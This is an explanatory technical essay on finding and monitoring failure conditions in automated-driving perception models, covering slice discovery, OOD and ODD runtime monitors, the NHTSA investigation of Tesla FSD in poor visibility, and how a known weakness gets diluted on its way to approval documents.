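Slice discovery starts from mistakes a model has made on labelled data. A slice is a subgroup of the data whose members have something in common, and an error slice is one on which the model does badly. Suppose the company's test set contains 20,000 pedestrians. The detector misses 400 of them, and 87 of those are among the 300 people photographed in low sun on a wet road. Slice discovery aims to pick out those 87 from the 400 without anyone specifying the condition in advance.

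Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced a widely used method in *Domino* (2022). It begins with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar pictures get similar embeddings, and so does a phrase that describes them. Domino then sorts the pictures into slices by maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

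For picture i, z<sub>i</sub> is the embedding, y<sub>i</sub> the correct label and ŷ<sub>i</sub> the model's answer, while S<sub>j</sub> is a candidate slice. The setting γ controls how much the labels and answers affect the grouping. When γ is zero, Domino groups pictures only by how alike they look, while at higher values it favours groups in which the model also makes the same kind of mistake. Domino then describes each slice using the closest matches from a large collection of phrases.

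Later researchers have tested Domino on data whose weak groups they already knew. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used a public benchmark of 886 settings, on which Domino consistently came second to the paper's new method. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) used four image datasets. In one, Waterbirds, a model has to tell land birds from water birds, but most birds of each kind appear against their usual habitat. The weak groups are land birds shown against water and water birds shown against land.

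For each weak group, Konforti and colleagues took the slice that matched it best and checked how many of the slice's ten most typical pictures belonged to the group. Depending on the dataset and the model, 41% to 86% of Domino's ten did, compared with 0% to 25% for Spotlight, a method that looks for dense regions of high error. Those ten pictures might still mislead a developer about the rest of the slice. With an ordinary neural network on Waterbirds, 53% of Domino's top ten came from the weak group, but only about 5% of the whole slice did. The error rate over that slice would therefore be a poor estimate of the error rate for birds on the wrong background.

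Konforti and colleagues' method, CB-SLICE, scored between 78% and 100% on the same measure. It works only with models that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size", and then use them to reach an answer. It also needs training data with those concepts labelled, so it could not identify wet roads as a cause of failure if nobody at the company had labelled them.

Some of the failures it found resemble the company's. In a task where a model adds two handwritten digits, the researchers coloured red 90% of the images that showed a pair of ones. The model read both digits correctly in the remaining images but still got the sum wrong, because it had rarely seen two ones without the colour. On Waterbirds, the known weak group was land birds on water, but the model classified about 80% of them correctly, so the background alone did not explain its mistakes. In one cluster of errors, it mistook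 land birds for water birds because it had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", and about 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized in the data were water birds.

The automatic descriptions are less reliable than the groups they describe. When Konforti and colleagues gave Domino's description step a slice of misclassified women's faces, it returned "man" as the explanation. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) found that Domino's descriptions could be very generic, and that its top slice held 64% of all missed detections, which makes the slice too broad to be of much use to a team.

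That paper's alternative is to choose the dimensions beforehand, in terms people understand, and search along them. SliceTeller does something similar. According to *CASPER* (2026), it looks for frequent patterns in a model's predictions and in the metadata, the information stored with each picture. Such a search could return "sun low and road wet" directly, but only if the metadata contain both facts. Developers can calculate the sun's elevation from the time and location, but somebody probably has to look at the pictures to label the road as wet.

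Every version of slice discovery works by grouping errors found in the collected data. If the company had collected all its images in a dry summer, there would have been no misses on wet roads to group, and slice discovery could not have identified wet roads as a failure condition.

### Learning from cars on the road

Field data can reveal conditions that developers had not imagined, simulated or photographed. Cars record their drives, and software flags events such as a test driver taking over, sudden braking or a pedestrian passing very close. Reviewers work out what happened and label the conditions. To calculate a failure rate, they must also count how often the same conditions occurred without a failure.

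Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method for emergency braking that counts false collision predictions, most of which never lead to braking, and estimates how often one does. Suppose a developer will tolerate one unnecessary braking per 100,000 km, and at most one false prediction in 50 leads to braking. The developer can then test for no more than one false prediction per 2,000 km, which takes much less driving. This advantage disappears if the one-in-50 estimate comes from older cars and no longer holds for the new software.

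Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing road testing, including simulation and tests of selected scenarios. They found substantial shortcomings in all ten and concluded that no alternative fully replaces field testing.

Developers also need to know which conditions their fleet has rarely or never encountered. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes labelling each stretch of a fleet's logs with one of 21 driving behaviours and with the ODD conditions at the time. The company could then see, for example, that its cars had hardly ever yielded to a pedestrian in low sun on a wet road. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes a similar check for training data, which would assign each data point to a scenario in the ODD and check that every scenario has enough data. Both methods are still proposals and have no results yet.

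When a car fails to detect a pedestrian in the field, the failure often goes unrecorded. If the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the car drives past and the log shows an uneventful trip. Reviewers learn of the failure only if another sensor, a person or a collision reveals it. Interventions are also an inconsistent record of failures, because cautious test drivers take over much earlier than relaxed ones. Other road users bear the risk while the company waits for data.

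### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose the developers retrain the detector and want to show that it now misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in low sun on a wet road. If the true miss rate is p and encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−pn</sup>. For 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%:

$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

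Statisticians call this the rule of three. With p = 0.001, the company needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set a distance for road tests. If low sun on a wet road makes up 1% of driving, and the company samples its driving at random, it needs about 300,000 encounters to collect 3,000 in those conditions.

The encounters have to be separate, since 3,000 video frames of the same person are close to a single trial. One miss fails the test. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the testers cannot then keep driving until the results improve, because this would raise the chance of passing a system that is not good enough.

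It takes far less testing to expose a high failure rate than to rule out a low one. If a detector finds 71% of pedestrians in low sun on a wet road, testing it on ten of them gives a 97% chance of at least one miss. A tester who suspects this condition could arrange those ten encounters in an afternoon. A car driven at random would have to pass about 670 pedestrians to meet ten in the condition, if it is as common on the road as in the company's test images. The detector would miss about 13 of the 670, and nothing would show that three of those misses had a common cause.

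The rule of three applies to a condition that somebody has already named. For conditions that nobody has named, developers can use the Good-Turing estimate, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces to the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing on the Enigma cipher. It gives the probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen:

$$\Pr(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

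Here n is the number of events so far and f<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds of event seen exactly once. If a fleet has logged 10,000 events and 120 kinds appear once each, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%. This is because an event removed at random from the log would be new to the rest only if it was the sole example of its kind, as 120 of the 10,000 are.

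The estimate is fairly accurate even in unfavourable cases. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case expected squared error at no more than 0.6179/n, where n is the number of events. For 10,000 events, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points.

But the 1.2% includes harmless new events as well as dangerous ones, so it combines Areas 3 and 4. It also depends on how finely the reviewers sort events into kinds. If they log "low sun" and "wet road" as separate kinds, the first time a car meets both at once will not count as new.

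Pal and colleagues show how much the share of use in states with few examples depends on how finely the states are defined. They cut recordings from motion sensors worn by two people into 1,533 short windows. Sorting the windows by activity gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement raised the number to 78, and the share in states with few examples grew. With the finest sorting, about 95% of use was in states with fewer than five examples. The share was similar for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Such a result is hard to avoid with samples this small and categories this fine, so it does not show that a model is unsafe in 95% of use.

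More driving may only slowly reduce the chance of encountering something new. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that triggering events may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many rare kinds together make up a substantial share of the events. Finding enough of them could then cost more than any company can afford, even if it has every known hazard under control.

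### What a usable finding contains

A cluster of images with the name "slice 14" cannot go into an ODD or a safety case. Before anyone can act on the company's finding, it needs four things:

| Part of the finding | Example |
|---|---|
| The condition, in observable terms | Sun below 15 degrees and a wet road surface |
| Error rate | 87 of 300 pedestrians missed, or 29% |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval from 24% to 34% |
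| Frequency in use | 4% of pedestrian encounters in the target city in winter |

If a condition is described in observable terms, an engineer can write an exclusion for it, and the running car may be able to recognise it. The interval shows that the 29% is not due to chance in a small sample, but it assumes 300 independent encounters. If the images came from three wet afternoons, the true uncertainty is larger.

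A condition's error rate matters more where the condition is more common. In the test images, low sun on a wet road made up 1.5% of encounters and produced 22% of the misses. In a city where it made up 4% of encounters, it would produce about 43% of the misses. The overall detection rate there would still be about 97.3%, above the detector's 97% requirement.

For a hazard with a known trigger, Betschinske and colleagues multiply the frequency of the trigger by the probability of failure when it occurs. Each estimate can have its own confidence level, and the error allowances add up. If the company is 97.5% confident that the miss rate is at most 34%, and 97.5% confident that the condition makes up at most 5% of encounters, it can be at least 95% confident that these misses affect no more than 1.7% of encounters.

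The frequency is often the hardest of the four to get. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) explains that estimating it from traffic, crash and weather records requires a completely new kind of analysis, and that triggering conditions may depend on one another. A weather service can tell the company how often it rains in the city, and an almanac gives the height of the sun, but neither records how many people cross the road while it is still wet and the sun is low.

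## Can a running system tell that it has left its domain?

Suppose the company excludes low sun on a wet road from the ODD. The exclusion protects people only if the car detects those conditions while it is driving. Engineers have two kinds of runtime check for this. An ODD monitor measures conditions such as speed, rain or location and compares them with the declared ODD. An OOD detector scores how much each input differs from the training data.

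An ODD monitor needs a written rule and a way to measure every condition in it. An OOD detector needs neither, so it might flag a condition that nobody thought to write down. But its score is only loosely related to whether the model is about to make a mistake.

### Checking measured conditions

An ODD monitor for the pedestrian detector would check the rule about low sun and wet roads several times a second. The car can calculate the sun's elevation from its clock and position. Water on the road is harder to measure. A rain sensor on the windscreen detects falling rain, but the pedestrian detector also fails on a street that is still wet after a shower. The company might infer wetness from recent rain or train a second model to recognise wet asphalt, though that model could have blind spots of its own.

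*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that most ODD monitors apply fixed rules, so engineers may be able to verify and certify them. A monitor's reliability still depends on the quality of those rules. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) designed a monitor for a self-parking car. It feeds measurements such as fog, light and sun angle into a probabilistic network, which estimates how far to trust the car's object detector at that moment. They also used an algorithm to learn the ODD's boundaries from simulated drives.

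The learned rules combine several attributes, as a rule for the pedestrian detector would have to, but some of the published examples conflict. For the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts any speed above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if the rain is below a limit. Another pair of rules permits operation in poorer visibility but forbids it in better visibility. Someone would have to resolve these conflicts before a car could rely on the rules.

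The German Aerospace Center has tested an ODD monitor in flight. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2023) first presented the work at a conference, and *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. The use case is an air taxi that must check for people on the ground before it lands. The tests used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. An onboard neural network processed the camera images to detect the mannequins.

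The researchers set the network's ODD using the available training data and their own judgement. The ODD covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of straight down, all inside a marked area of one airfield. Even altitude could not be read directly from the drone's positioning system, which gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth. The monitor had to subtract the height of the terrain, which it took from a map.

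The team made twelve flights in October 2022 and deliberately broke the limits in several of them, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 target objects.

| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of the network's detections that were correct) | 74% | 96% |
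| Recall (share of the objects that it found) | 51% | 87% |

The limits separated images on which the network worked well from those on which it worked badly, but the size of the difference depends on the flight plan, since more flights at 80 metres would have lowered the overall figures further. All the flights were in good daylight at a single airfield, and the researchers had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot. Inside the ODD, the network still missed 13% of the objects, and an ODD monitor cannot help with those.

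On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so altitude, speed and angle were all within the ODD. A second check, which measured how much of each image consisted of edges on a scale from 0 to 1, could have caught the fault. No blurred image scored above 0.01, and no image from the comparison flights scored below 0.1. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of the variety of grey levels) were about the same with and without the tape.

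The group has since turned to road vehicles. *Domain Transfer of ODD Monitoring from Aviation to Automotive* (Jünger, Torens and colleagues, 2025) deals with fog, which can make camera-based software much less reliable.

### Scoring the input

The edge measurement is a simple form of OOD detection. The German researchers calculated the four image properties for every training image and used the distribution of values to choose cutoffs beyond which they had too little data to trust the network. Checking one property at a time has the same weakness as an ODD made of separate ranges. A picture of low sun on a wet road might have a fairly ordinary brightness and number of edges, but an unusual combination of the two.

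Most OOD detectors use numbers from inside the model. A neural network that classifies images first turns each picture into a list of features, then uses the features to calculate a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax converts the logits into positive shares that add up to 1. The oldest and simplest OOD score is the largest of these shares, known as the maximum softmax probability:

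$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z<sub>k</sub> is the logit for class k. A high value means the model strongly favours one class, and the detector treats a low value as a sign that the input is OOD.

The energy score uses the same logits but skips the division:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of a model's logits. It is the negative of what researchers call the energy, so a high score means a familiar input. Suppose a model gives one picture logits of 6, 2 and 1 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "lamp post", and gives another picture logits of 2, −2 and −3 for the same labels. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the maximum softmax probability is about 0.976 for both pictures, but the energy scores are 6.0 and 2.0. If familiar pictures usually score around 6, the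 energy score would flag the second picture, while the softmax score would pass it.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead of the logits:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The list h(x) contains the features of the new picture, and μ<sub>c</sub> is the average list for training pictures of class c. The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary, both individually and together. The formula gives the distance from the picture to the nearest class, scaling differences by this normal variation. If the features are independent, a difference of 2 in a feature adds 16 to the total if its standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 if its standard deviation is 4. A large distance suggests an OOD input.

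Researchers designed most of these methods for classifying whole images, and there are few for detecting objects within them. This matters for a pedestrian detector because its worst error is to miss a person, and a score based on the objects it reports cannot indicate that it missed someone.

Each score needs a threshold, which developers usually set using familiar data because they seldom have examples of the inputs they are worried about. They score some held-back images from the training distribution and choose the value that, say, 95% of them pass. The detector will then raise a false alarm on about 5% of familiar images. A stricter threshold catches more OOD inputs but makes the model unavailable more often, and the German researchers describe their cutoff as a trade-off between the two.

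Researchers report detector performance with two main metrics. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR@95, for which lower is better, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

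Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Detectors using the softmax score, the energy score and two similar methods accepted over 60% of OOD pictures on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones (a measure called FPR@95).

The rates were even higher for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data, but the scores wrongly accepted more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from a third. SNLI poses the same kind of question with sentences from a different source, so the model may well have answered many of them correctly, in which case accepting them did no harm.

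### Why most alarms can be false

OOD inputs are rare in most uses, which makes alarms less informative than the test figures suggest. Suppose 0.1% of a car's camera frames are truly OOD, and a detector catches 95% of those with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct:

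$$\Pr(\text{OOD} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.9\%$$

At ten camera frames a second, the detector would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour. The AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. If the scores for familiar and OOD frames follow two bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99.

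For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1% with no loss of detection, but a stricter test usually detects fewer OOD events. The company could instead require three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If errors in successive frames were independent, the false-alarm rate would drop to about 0.01%, the detector would still catch 86% of OOD events, and most alarms would be correct. But successive frames show nearly the same scene. A harmless shop window flagged in one frame will probably be flagged in the next two, so the real gain would be much smaller.

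The share of correct alarms also changes from place to place. Suppose the detector flags 95% of frames with low sun on a wet road as OOD, and wrongly flags 5% of other frames. In a city where that condition makes up 4% of frames, about 44% of its alarms would be correct. A company that measured the share in a dry city, where the condition is rarer, would get a much lower figure for the same software.

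The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. In the German design, a safety switch marks the network's output as untrustworthy, a warning light comes on, and a display counts recent violations so that the pilot can decide whether to abort. A drone can also hover while somebody looks again. A car in traffic has fewer options. If it brakes at every alarm, it may be hit from behind, and if it prompts the driver to take over every few seconds, the driver will probably start to ignore the prompts.

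### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some mistakes, because models sometimes get familiar inputs wrong. It could also flag unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for error, and that a runtime monitor should reject the model's wrong answers. They call the inputs that the model gets wrong "out of model scope".

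They tested how much this matters with 27 OOD datasets and two neural networks. Because they had built the datasets, they knew which images were OOD and could simulate a detector that identified them perfectly. Some datasets contained objects from classes that the network had never learned, so it could not classify them correctly. Even there, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the researchers changed the brightness or sharpness of the images, or altered them deliberately to fool the network.

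The simulated detector also rejected correct answers. When the researchers brightened one set of test images by a factor of two, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that counted all the brightened images as OOD would reject four correct answers for every wrong one. At a factor of four, accuracy was 38%, and rejecting them all would make more sense. The definition of OOD doesn't specify at what brightness between those two levels a detector should start rejecting images.

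The company's test data show both problems. Suppose an OOD detector flagged all 300 people in low sun on a wet road and nobody else. It would catch 87 of the pedestrian detector's 400 misses but not the other 313, and it would discard 213 correct detections.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking changed when they scored the monitors on detecting the network's errors instead of OOD images. They therefore recommend testing monitors on errors, which most existing methods allow with little or no change. Developers normally give the monitor all the training images as examples of safe inputs, including those the network gets wrong. Leaving those images out slightly improved a simple monitor, which caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with about the same precision.

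OOD detection also has theoretical limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in several settings it is not learnable in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") sense. A problem is PAC learnable if an algorithm given enough examples will very probably come close to the best possible result. The difficulty is that the algorithm learns only from familiar data but has to separate it from whatever turns up later, some of which may look just the same.

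The same researchers add that some conditions in their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they give theoretical support for some existing methods. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, where one number of training examples is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard, and the paper provides algorithms for the cases that can be learned. However, a developer may have no way to find out how many examples their own case needs.

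Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that a classifier's features and logits don't measure whether a picture comes from a different distribution, which is what the developer wants to know. Training a model to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes either of them from an aeroplane. Its features can show whether a picture is unusual for a cat-and-dog classifier, and its logits can show how uncertain the classifier is about which label to choose.

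In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. The softmax score can also be unreliable for familiar pictures. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a model may not give any one label a high probability even though it has seen many similar pictures.

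Li and colleagues then tried the usual remedies. Larger models trained on more data did better, but in the hardest comparison they improved extremely slowly. Even the largest model gave some OOD and familiar pictures indistinguishable features, so any detector using those features would have an error of more than 5%. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. However, the researchers needed OOD examples to choose those features, and a choice that helped with one dataset made results worse on others.

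Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the model to be unsure about a collection of unusual images. This usually improved detection of unfamiliar classes, but reduced accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images by more than 10%. The company should be wary of this remedy, because a pedestrian detector trained to be unsure about glare could find even fewer people in it. Li and colleagues suggest that when the correct labels have not changed, developers may do better to make the model cope with the new conditions than to flag them. For the company, that would mean collecting many more images of low sun on wet roads.

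These criticisms apply most strongly to detectors that rely on a classifier's own features or logits. The German edge measurement uses neither, and it completely separated the blurred images from the clear ones. Hodge and colleagues argue more generally for keeping OOD detection, because the training data will cover part of a complex ODD poorly and a safe system needs to detect when it is operating there. They treat the detector as one part of a plan that also sets out what the system does after an alarm and how engineers investigate the alarm.

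Out-of-distribution detectors seem most useful for large changes, such as a damaged camera or thick fog. They are much less reliable when an unfamiliar scene looks nearly normal, so the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the model is right.

### Combining the monitors

An experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* measured what different monitors add to one another when a model has to find the runway in images taken during landing. An ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, and an OOD detector checked the same four image properties as the German researchers did. A third monitor looked for signs of error in the model's internal values, rejecting any detection whose values fell outside the range recorded for correct detections in training.

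The model made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic images. Each figure in the table is a share of all the images.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD monitor | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD detector | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model-error monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

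Together the monitors caught about half of the errors. Their combined gain was nearly the sum of their individual gains, so they mostly caught different errors. But they rejected about 41% of all images, and the model had made an error on only a quarter of those. Among the accepted images, the error rate was 17.7%, only slightly below the 20.2% with no monitor. The researchers used a strict accuracy test, so some of the errors were runways that the model found but placed imprecisely. Even so, they judge the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

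They then corrupted the images. With the mildest level of random noise, the OOD detector caught every error by rejecting almost every image, including those the model got right. In mild fog it caught only about a third of the errors and needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Under heavy noise, the model-error monitor caught fewer than 6% of the errors, probably because the noise disrupts the internal values it relies on. The ODD monitor could not have helped, since the corruption left the recorded position and angle unchanged.

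### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

The clearest case from public roads is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to intervene. In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing the combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver.

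In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, PE24031, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, when it published its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The conditions that concern NHTSA include glare and airborne obstructions.

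A late alert may be nearly useless. At 100 km/h a car travels about 28 metres every second, and a driver who has relied on the system for an hour needs time to look up, understand the problem and brake. A monitor can therefore correctly detect that visibility has fallen, but too late to prevent a crash.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis is that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been in the cars at the time. That doesn't mean the update would have prevented those three, and it suggests that Tesla did not expect the update to make a difference in the other six.

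Tesla has been more confident in public. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said it had made a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

Nine is probably a minimum. Tesla told the investigators that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period.

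The count is also a poor measure of how often the system fails, because the investigators started from crashes and did not see the drives on which the system warned the driver in time.

NHTSA closed PE24031 on 18 March 2026 and moved the case to a more detailed stage, engineering analysis EA26002. According to Digital Trends (2026), the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, compared with about 2.4 million in the first stage. On 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage with and without FSD, and for the distance at which the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked for a technical account of photon-counting and the tests behind it.

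In one request, NHTSA asks Tesla for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document the company had already given the agency. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, and the title alone doesn't show what Tesla knew, because it could describe a finding or a proposal that engineers later rejected, or it could be a joke.

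In another request, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe which reduced-visibility conditions the system will recognise, and which it "cannot recognize". For those it does recognise, NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to detect the obstruction after it first appears, and how long it then takes to issue any alert. Tesla can list the conditions the system cannot recognise only if somebody has looked for them, for example by testing the system in measured levels of fog and glare. They may not show up in the system's own logs, because a drive looks uneventful if the system missed the glare but the car did not crash.

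According to the letter, the alerts matter even though the driver is responsible for the car, because the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene. A driver who sees glare still cannot see what the software has failed to detect, and without an alert may assume that it is working properly.

The visibility case remained open in October 2026. A Digital Trends timeline of Tesla investigations, published after a crash on 13 October, shows no recall or closure since the March upgrade, and no published reply from Tesla to NHTSA's letter.

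## How does a known failure condition go missing from the approval document?

Someone at the company has measured the pedestrian detector's 71% detection rate in low sun on a wet road. The risk team decides whether to approve the detector, but it will probably never open the test log, which has a row for each of the 20,000 pedestrians in the test set. The team relies on documents that other people wrote from the log or from one another's summaries.

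### From the test log to the operating limits

The table shows what could happen to the finding at a company where everyone is honest and reasonably competent.

| Record | What it contains about low sun on a wet road |
|---|---|
| Test log | 300 rows, 87 of them misses, scattered among 20,000 |
| Issue tracker | A ticket headed "Low recall in slice 14" |
| Triage notes | "Deferred to next retraining" |
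| Evaluation summary | 98.0% of pedestrians found, 97% requirement met |
| Risk assessment | Camera misses 2% of pedestrians |
| Approval document | 98.0% found, declared ODD, no exclusions |
| Operating limits | "Performance may be reduced in poor visibility" |

The log contains the whole finding, but its 400 errors look unrelated unless someone groups the right rows. Suppose a tester runs a slice-discovery tool, gets a cluster of misses and opens a ticket in the issue tracker, the software developers use to record and assign faults. The ticket identifies the cluster only by the number the tool gave it. The tester suspects wet asphalt and mentions this to a colleague in a chat message, but nobody attaches the message to the ticket.

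At triage, the developers rank tickets by how serious each fault is and how often it occurs. They probably take the frequency from the test set, where the condition accounts for 1.5% of pedestrians, so a milder fault that affects a tenth of all images may well rank higher. The developers decide to collect more images for the next version and close the ticket as deferred. A few weeks later, a colleague writes the evaluation summary from the list of open tickets, which no longer includes slice 14.

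An analyst on the risk team now has only the camera's overall miss rate, 2%. Suppose the car also has a radar that misses 5% of pedestrians, independently of the camera. The analyst calculates that both sensors miss the same person with a probability of 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. In low sun on a wet road, where the camera misses 29% of pedestrians, the probability is 0.29 × 0.05, or about one in 70. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, but without the 29% figure they have no reason to calculate the risk separately for those conditions.

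The team approves the ODD that the developers declared, and a technical writer turns it into operating limits for the owner. The writer knows that cameras do badly in poor visibility and says so in the manual. A driver who reads this will think of fog, and may not apply the warning on a bright evening after a shower, when visibility seems excellent.

### Four gaps

In this story, the developers never pass the finding on. The 71% figure is in a closed ticket, and the risk team receives nothing that would lead it to ask about it. Someone who later investigated a crash could find the ticket within an hour.

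A finding can also appear in the approval document with too little detail for the risk team to work out which condition is dangerous or how dangerous it is. The document might include the 87 misses only in an average, or refer only to "reduced performance in challenging light". This is harder to deal with than a complete omission, because the developers can point to that text and sincerely believe they disclosed the problem.

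In other cases the approval document records the failure condition, but the system is released without the protection the document requires. Suppose the risk team sees the 71% and approves the detector on condition that the feature switches off in low sun on a wet road. The car has no reliable way to measure water on the road, so the engineers postpone the switch-off until they have a better sensor, and the feature goes on sale without the switch-off. Pedestrians then face a higher risk than the residual risk the team accepted.

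The fourth gap is between the company and people outside it. A risk team might knowingly accept a 29% miss rate in a Level 2 feature because the driver is watching the road, but the driver then needs to know when the camera is likely to fail. NHTSA has raised this problem with Tesla over its low-visibility crashes. A regulator that receives only the overall detection rate also can't tell when failures are likely.

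These gaps need different responses. More detailed test reports would help if a finding was diluted, but not if the engineers never built a switch-off.

### How 71% becomes 98%

A document can dilute a finding with accurate numbers, because the overall miss rate averages the detector's 29% in low sun on a wet road with its 1.59% elsewhere. If q is the share of pedestrian encounters that take place in the condition, the overall miss rate is

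$$M(q) = 0.29\,q + 0.0159\,(1 - q)$$

With q at 1.5%, as in the test images, M is 2.0%. Now the company expands to a wetter city further north, where q is 12%. The table compares 20,000 pedestrians in each place.

| | Test images | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in low sun on a wet road | 300 | 2,400 |
| Missed in that condition | 87 | 696 |
| Missed elsewhere | 313 | 280 |
| Total missed | 400 | 976 |
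| Overall detection rate | 98.0% | 95.1% |

Total misses more than double, and the detector falls short of its 97% requirement, although neither the model nor the ODD has changed. Even if the 29% miss rate were really 24%, the favourable end of its confidence interval, the detector would find only 95.7% of pedestrians in the new city.

With both miss rates, the risk team could have predicted this. Setting M to 3% and solving for q shows that the detector meets its requirement only where the condition makes up less than about 5% of encounters. The team could have compared that limit with the weather records of any city on the expansion list. It could not have calculated the limit from the overall figure alone, because a detector that found 98% of people in every condition would also score 98.0% on the test set. That detector would keep the same score in the new city.

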